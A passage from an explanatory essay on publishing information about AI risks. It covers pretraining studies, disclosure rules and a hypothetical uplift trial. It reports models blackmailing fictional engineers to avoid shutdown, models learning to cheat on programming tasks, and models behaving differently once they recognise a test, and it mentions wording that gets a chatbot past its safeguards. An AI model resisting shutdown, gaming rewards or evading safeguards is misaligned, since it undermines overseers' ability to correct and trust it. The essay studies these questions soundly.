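| Ordinary text plus 1% about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement after removing discussion of AI suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed about 9 percent of all documents, including neutral ones, so this result does not show how much of the effect came from warnings or threat models.

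Adding stories of misbehaviour had a surprisingly small effect. The researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 such documents for each scenario, but misaligned choices rose by 6 percentage points, and they didn't rise at all in scenarios the documents didn't cover. With the added stories, the model made misaligned choices close to half the time, about what random guessing would produce.

After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training. The effect of a published story may therefore depend partly on when a developer uses it in training, and the story's author cannot control that.

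Stories of good behaviour had a larger and more lasting effect. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Many of the stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, like the stories of recovery that seem to reduce suicidal thoughts.

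These models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. They also only chose between written options, and a model that picks the deceptive answer in a quiz might not carry out a deception that takes many steps.

### Whether real publications have changed models

In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers believe this behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to The Next Web (2026). If so, science fiction and warnings about AI helped cause the behaviour they describe.

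The explanation is plausible but unproven. In October 2026, Silicon Canals, a technology news site, corrected an article that had presented it as fact. To test it properly, Anthropic would have to train the same model again without those stories. Later Claude models scored at or near zero on the blackmail test, but they may have encountered descriptions of the test during pretraining. If so, the publicity made the test less useful, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

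More direct evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, who found that text from earlier papers on misaligned AI had influenced their model's behaviour in some tests. This is according to mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a web page that reproduces parts of their paper. But the influence was not always harmful. When they trained a model on a mixture that included 1 percent artificial documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, the documents taught it how to cheat but did not by themselves make it misaligned (mbgsec, 2025).

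Broader misbehaviour appeared only after the model had learned to cheat in practice. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) explains that the researchers could prevent this misbehaviour with documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad. Like Hu's experiment with rewards for cheating, this suggests that published text may affect a model's behaviour partly by shaping how the model interprets its later training.

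All these studies concern AI systems that misbehave on their own. None tested whether accounts of people misusing AI make a model more willing to help with an attack. A news story about a chatbot that helped a terrorist could teach a model that chatbots comply with such requests, or that people strongly disapprove when they do.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed all of these documents, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. The milder filter used a small AI model to review some of them and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing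 power needed to train the model.

The researchers tested the models with biology questions that stood in for dangerous information. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The other safeguards the team tested withstood less than a tenth as much training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't correct after release.

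A filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in the question. Filtering therefore gives less protection if a model can search the web, because it can find published documents it never trained on and use them to help a user. Adding false information to the training text did not solve the problem either, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even inaccurate text made them more familiar with the subject.

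Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model can pick up bad behaviour from many sources and may need to recognise it to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from few documents.

Some companies already filter their training text. Goldman (2025) reports in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that OpenAI said it removed hazardous biological information when training an open-weight model, reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance* and heads the research group EleutherAI, told Goldman that AI companies reveal very little about their training data.

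The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave more detail about its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, while a similar version without these cuts solved 90.5 percent.

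The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but left most of its hacking ability intact. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent of the tasks. So the new model became much better at hacking even without the additional material. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the cuts probably did not affect what K3 had already learned.

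Moonshot removed practice tasks as well as text, so its figures cannot show how much a model learns from published accounts of attacks. They do show that one developer can achieve only so much alone. By Moonshot's count, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the tasks on the same test, and an attacker could download that model instead.

### The case for keeping new threat models private

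After Hu and colleagues published their results, some AI safety writers argued for keeping certain threat models off the public internet. A human attacker may never find an obscure blog post, but the software that collects training text probably will. A future model might then act on a scenario it would not otherwise have considered. On this view, someone who thinks of a new danger should tell only the people able to do something about it. The argument is strongest for scenarios that are new, hard to think of without special expertise, and potentially catastrophic. Secrecy can do little about scenarios that are already widely discussed.

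One post is a tiny share of the training data, and the experiments suggest it would have little effect on a model's behaviour, since it took the equivalent of thousands of posts to produce modest changes. But a striking scenario is usually retold elsewhere, and every retelling adds to the amount of text. Hu and colleagues also warn that more capable models may need less text to change their behaviour.

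The reply is weaker for technical knowledge. If only a few documents contain a precise fact, one more could noticeably change what a model learns. The risk from training data is therefore a better reason to leave out technical details than to keep a general warning secret.

Another reply is that a model capable of carrying out a catastrophic attack could think of the scenario itself, so secrecy would deprive defenders of a warning while keeping little from the model. But there may be a period, of unknown length, when models can carry out plans they could not have devised. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people who can carry out a plan but not devise it, and the same could be true of AI systems.

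Developers can also filter dangerous scenarios out of training data, but a new scenario may not contain any of the terms their filters look for. Authors who rely on filtering would need every developer of a capable model to cooperate, and they usually can't find out what a company filters. For general scenarios, results from Tice and colleagues suggest that adding examples of good behaviour would work better than removing bad ones. The researchers still see a use for filtering some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

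Secrecy has drawbacks too. Researchers outside the largest companies would know less about the dangers those companies take most seriously, and could not point out mistakes or suggest defences. As a compromise, online forums could show sensitive posts only to logged-in members, a simple form of tiered disclosure. This would keep the posts away from most automated collection while letting many researchers read them, but any member could still copy a post to a public website.

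## Rules for deciding what to publish about AI misuse

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that people who treat publishing as a choice between openness and secrecy overlook the many ways to share a warning with only some people, such as a members-only forum. AI companies have since written their own guidelines, and California and New York have passed laws on what the companies must disclose. These rules overlap a good deal but differ on how much outsiders need to see before they can trust a company's safety claims.

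### Whom to tell, how much and when

According to Lewis and colleagues, nobody can sort biological information neatly into safe findings to publish and dangerous ones to withhold. The same finding often helps both doctors and attackers, and most findings add only a little to what is already public. As Shevlane and Dafoe also argue, the danger depends on how skilled the likely attackers are, and even a fact that experts could easily discover may help unskilled attackers.

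Both openness and secrecy can backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that the weapons must be useful and began developing its own. In 2013, researchers identified what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could copy it, and the journal agreed because there was no treatment. As a result, few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

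Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what to publish before they start, because a late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In 2011, a US advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on bird flu after one of the scientists had described his results at a conference. The long public dispute that followed revealed which experiments worried the experts.

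Researchers should then estimate how much the information would help defenders and attackers, and release it in the way that gives defenders the greatest advantage. If an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. Information that lets attackers succeed with less money, time or skill is also especially risky. Researchers should also consider future technology, because a later AI model may be able to work out what they left out.

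The paper advises caution when the danger is uncertain, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. It also says that information that reduces the uncertainty is very valuable. These two pieces of advice conflicted in the toxin case, because the researchers withheld the sequence as a precaution, but other scientists needed it to find out how dangerous the toxin was. The paper gives no rule for resolving such conflicts, and nobody has tested whether following its advice reduces harm.

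### When any one of several people can publish

Withholding information achieves little if another researcher with the same information publishes it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each publish something without the others' consent, whether it gets published depends on the person most optimistic about the effects of publishing.

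Suppose five teams discover the same dangerous detail and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team has a 10 percent chance of wrongly believing the opposite. If each team decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). If they agree to publish only when at least three of the five are in favour, the chance falls below 1 percent. Both figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. Real teams read the same papers and talk to the same people, so a vote would protect them less.

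Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should discuss the decision or defer to the group. Giving every team a veto would create the opposite problem of blocking useful warnings. If each of five teams independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful warning, there would be a 41 percent chance that it never appeared. A majority can also be wrong because its members share an interest. For example, five AI companies voting on whether to reveal a weakness in all their chatbots would all have a commercial interest in keeping quiet.

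The scientists who gave their chatbot conversations to The New York Times faced a version of this problem. Esvelt withheld some of his conversations, but withholding them would have achieved little if another scientist had shared something similar.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI companies can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum proposed such rules in 2025 for tests of whether AI could help people create biological threats. Its guidelines reflect discussions among its member companies and sort information by its intended audience.

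| Audience | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, an outline of the methods, who took part, which models the testers used, a harmless example task, the main results and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other AI developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and techniques for improving the model's performance |
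| Only those who need the information to act, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

Companies may be more willing to follow rules they helped write than rules imposed on them, as Austrian newspapers seem to have been with guidelines for reporting on suicide. But the companies also have an interest in how much outsiders learn, and the tiers lean towards caution, since under them information should reach a wider audience only if there is high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

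Many of the categories depend on what a test finds. If it reveals an exploitable weakness, the testers should keep it private until the developer fixes it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. An unfixed weakness would be as useful to attackers after a year as before, but without a deadline the developer could put off the repair indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure of software flaws usually includes a deadline for this reason.

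The Forum's guidelines are unclear about whether to name a model that performs badly. Under these guidelines, testers should avoid drawing attention to models that readily give harmful information and have poor safeguards, but they should name a model that is already publicly available so that outside experts can help fix it. Tech Against Terrorism named the least safe models in its ranking of 27, and the guidelines would support arguments both for and against doing so.

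Experts also disagreed about whether testers should publish their techniques for improving a model's performance in a test, such as giving it extra tools. Many thought they should. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that testers publish their general approach or how many hours they spent on these techniques.

Some experts argue that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when it finds that the model has one. A test that finds no such ability gives attackers little, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the company tried hard enough to find it. This seems sensible, but it means the public will learn less about the tests as models become more dangerous.

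### What outsiders need in order to check a claim

By contrast, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that companies by default publish enough for outsiders to judge their tests, leaving out only sensitive details. A company can give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in its report. The standard was designed for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Reports receive full, half or no credit for each criterion.

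| Information | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | Public description of the attacker, the type of threat and the AI ability that would help |
| Example question | Public, without hazardous details | Public, without hazardous details, and with a sample answer |
| Techniques for improving performance | Mostly for trusted networks | Public in detail, except for sensitive parts |
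| Interpretation of results | Public risk level, with detailed reasoning for trusted networks | Public reasoning, including what would have changed the conclusion and any notable disagreements |
| Ways past safeguards | Only for those who need to act | Sensitive details may go to an independent body instead of the public |

The two guides disagree less about threat models than they seem to, because a few general sentences can satisfy STREAM. It is harder to agree on how much to publish about techniques for improving performance. A technique that gets better answers for a tester may also work for an attacker, but a low score means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried. The Forum's caution is least convincing when applied to how results are interpreted. If a company reveals that a score above 60 percent would have changed its conclusion, readers can check whether it moved the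 threshold afterwards, and an attacker learns almost nothing.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only ever partly met, and seven were not met by any report. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented Gemini test at least partly met five of 19 relevant criteria, and the best-documented Claude test 11 of 23.

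None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusions. Both guides ask for an example question with the hazardous parts removed, so information hazards are a weak reason to omit one. But the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and the people who graded them had helped design it. The companies have released several generations of models since then, and their newer reports may be better.

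Omissions can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one answer from a list. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and the designers published their recommendation only later, so this was not deliberate concealment.

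Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its earlier models. When the graders added human experts' scores for comparison, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. The comparison might interest an attacker, but without it readers could not tell whether the scores were worrying.

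Secrecy can also let companies exaggerate, because nobody can check a company's claim that its model is too dangerous to describe. Companies in other industries have used secrecy to hide danger. STREAM cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

Much of what AI companies withhold would be of little use to attackers. tairc reports in *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps concerned training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these private, though some training data could also be hazardous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the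 Canadian government, is closer to STREAM and advises evaluators to document their methods, measures and data.

An independent body's statement is useful only if that body could examine the model properly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks and can usually see only a model's answers, not its internal workings. Two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With such limited time and access, an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability and wrongly reassure the public.

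Giving evaluators more access makes leaks more damaging, since evaluators might learn how to get past a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* also recommends limits on sharing between government institutes, which would share testing standards by default but decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods. They could then agree on what makes a good test without circulating the most sensitive instructions for running it.

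### What the law requires and what companies may remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. When those with more than $500 million in annual revenue release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law encourages but does not require companies to follow the industry's best practices, so a report could comply with the law and still do badly on STREAM.

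Companies may remove whatever is necessary to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or their trade secrets. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and an investigator could later find out what. But the company decides what is necessary, and it may be tempted to call a commercial secret a public safety matter. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

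The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion fits the idea of uplift but doesn't account for attention hazards, since a chatbot could still point someone to the right public source.

Companies send California's emergency services office confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use only internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But Martinez (2025) raises the concern that companies have the right to remove information only from documents they publish, so they may worry about giving the state trade secrets or their business partners' information.

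New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes almost the same rules on removing information, including the duty to explain each removal and keep the original for five years. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2028 (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

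An early bill in the New York State Senate would have let the attorney general see a company's complete safety plan on request and required companies to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Both provisions would have made it easier to catch a company that removed too much. Morrison Foerster's summary of the final law mentions neither.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the EU's AI Office receives a fuller report. The code also provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify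 what this means.

Like the Forum's tiers, all three sets of rules give the public a summary and the authorities more detail. They set a minimum for what companies publish but no maximum. A company may remove a dangerous detail but does not have to, and the rules do not restrict what journalists or independent researchers publish about the same model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, the government uses wax seals to prove that its letters are genuine. An AI company wants to know whether its chatbot could help beginners forge the seals. It asks 60 people with no experience of the craft to copy a practice seal that the government has never used. Half have only reference books, and the other half also have the chatbot with its safeguards switched off.

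Three of the 30 people with only books succeed (10 percent), compared with 12 of the 30 with the chatbot (40 percent). The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 51. The chatbot helps most with one difficult step. The testers also find a way to word requests that gets the public version of the chatbot to help despite its safeguards.

Before the test, the company had decided who would see what, as Lewis and colleagues recommend. Its plan largely follows the Forum's tiers.

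| Audience | What the company shares | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety staff | The wording that defeats the safeguards, the full conversations and the relevant training data | Immediately |
| Trusted experts at the government's seal office, an AI safety institute and other AI companies | The difficult step, the detailed methods and the full reasoning about the risk | As soon as the company has checked the results |
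| The public | Who took part, both success rates, the range, the study's limitations and an example question with the difficult step removed | After the company has repaired the safeguards |

The seal office needs to know about the difficult step early because it can redesign the seal to make that step harder. It doesn't need the wording that gets past the safeguards, because only the company can fix those.

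STREAM's main criteria do not cover trials with human participants, but its preliminary advice is to state the limitations of such trials clearly. One limitation here is that the practice seal might be easier to copy than a real one. In the spirit of STREAM, the company could also publish what result would have changed its conclusion. It could let the AI safety institute test the repaired safeguards and publish whether they work, without revealing the wording.

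Critics who favour openness would object that the company chose which experts to trust. A small firm that makes seals for town councils might not be on the list, so it would not learn which step to make harder. Independent researchers could not repeat the test or check it for mistakes. The company could partly address this objection by letting outsiders apply for access, but each new member of the network would make a leak more likely.

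Critics who favour secrecy would object to publishing the success rates. A forger who had never considered using a chatbot would learn that it might quadruple his chances, and that one beginner in ten succeeds with books alone. The seal office already has these numbers, so publishing them does not help it redesign the seal. These critics would announce only that the company had found a risk and dealt with it.

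But without the numbers, nobody outside the trusted group could tell whether the chatbot raised the success rate by 2 points or by 30, or whether the company had exaggerated the danger to advertise its product. If the chatbot runs only on the company's computers and the repair works, publishing the rates seems worth the risk, because a forger who reads them can no longer easily get the same help. If people can download the model, the company can't repair every copy, so it should wait until the seal office has changed the seal. It should also set a date in advance so that the delay does not become permanent.

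If the chatbot had made no difference, the company could have published nearly all of its methods. Readers would mainly want to know whether the company had tested the chatbot hard enough, and a forger would learn little from a failure.

The plan could still fail if another company ran a similar test and published the difficult step. The company should therefore discuss its plan with other developers before the test begins, while none of them has a result to announce.
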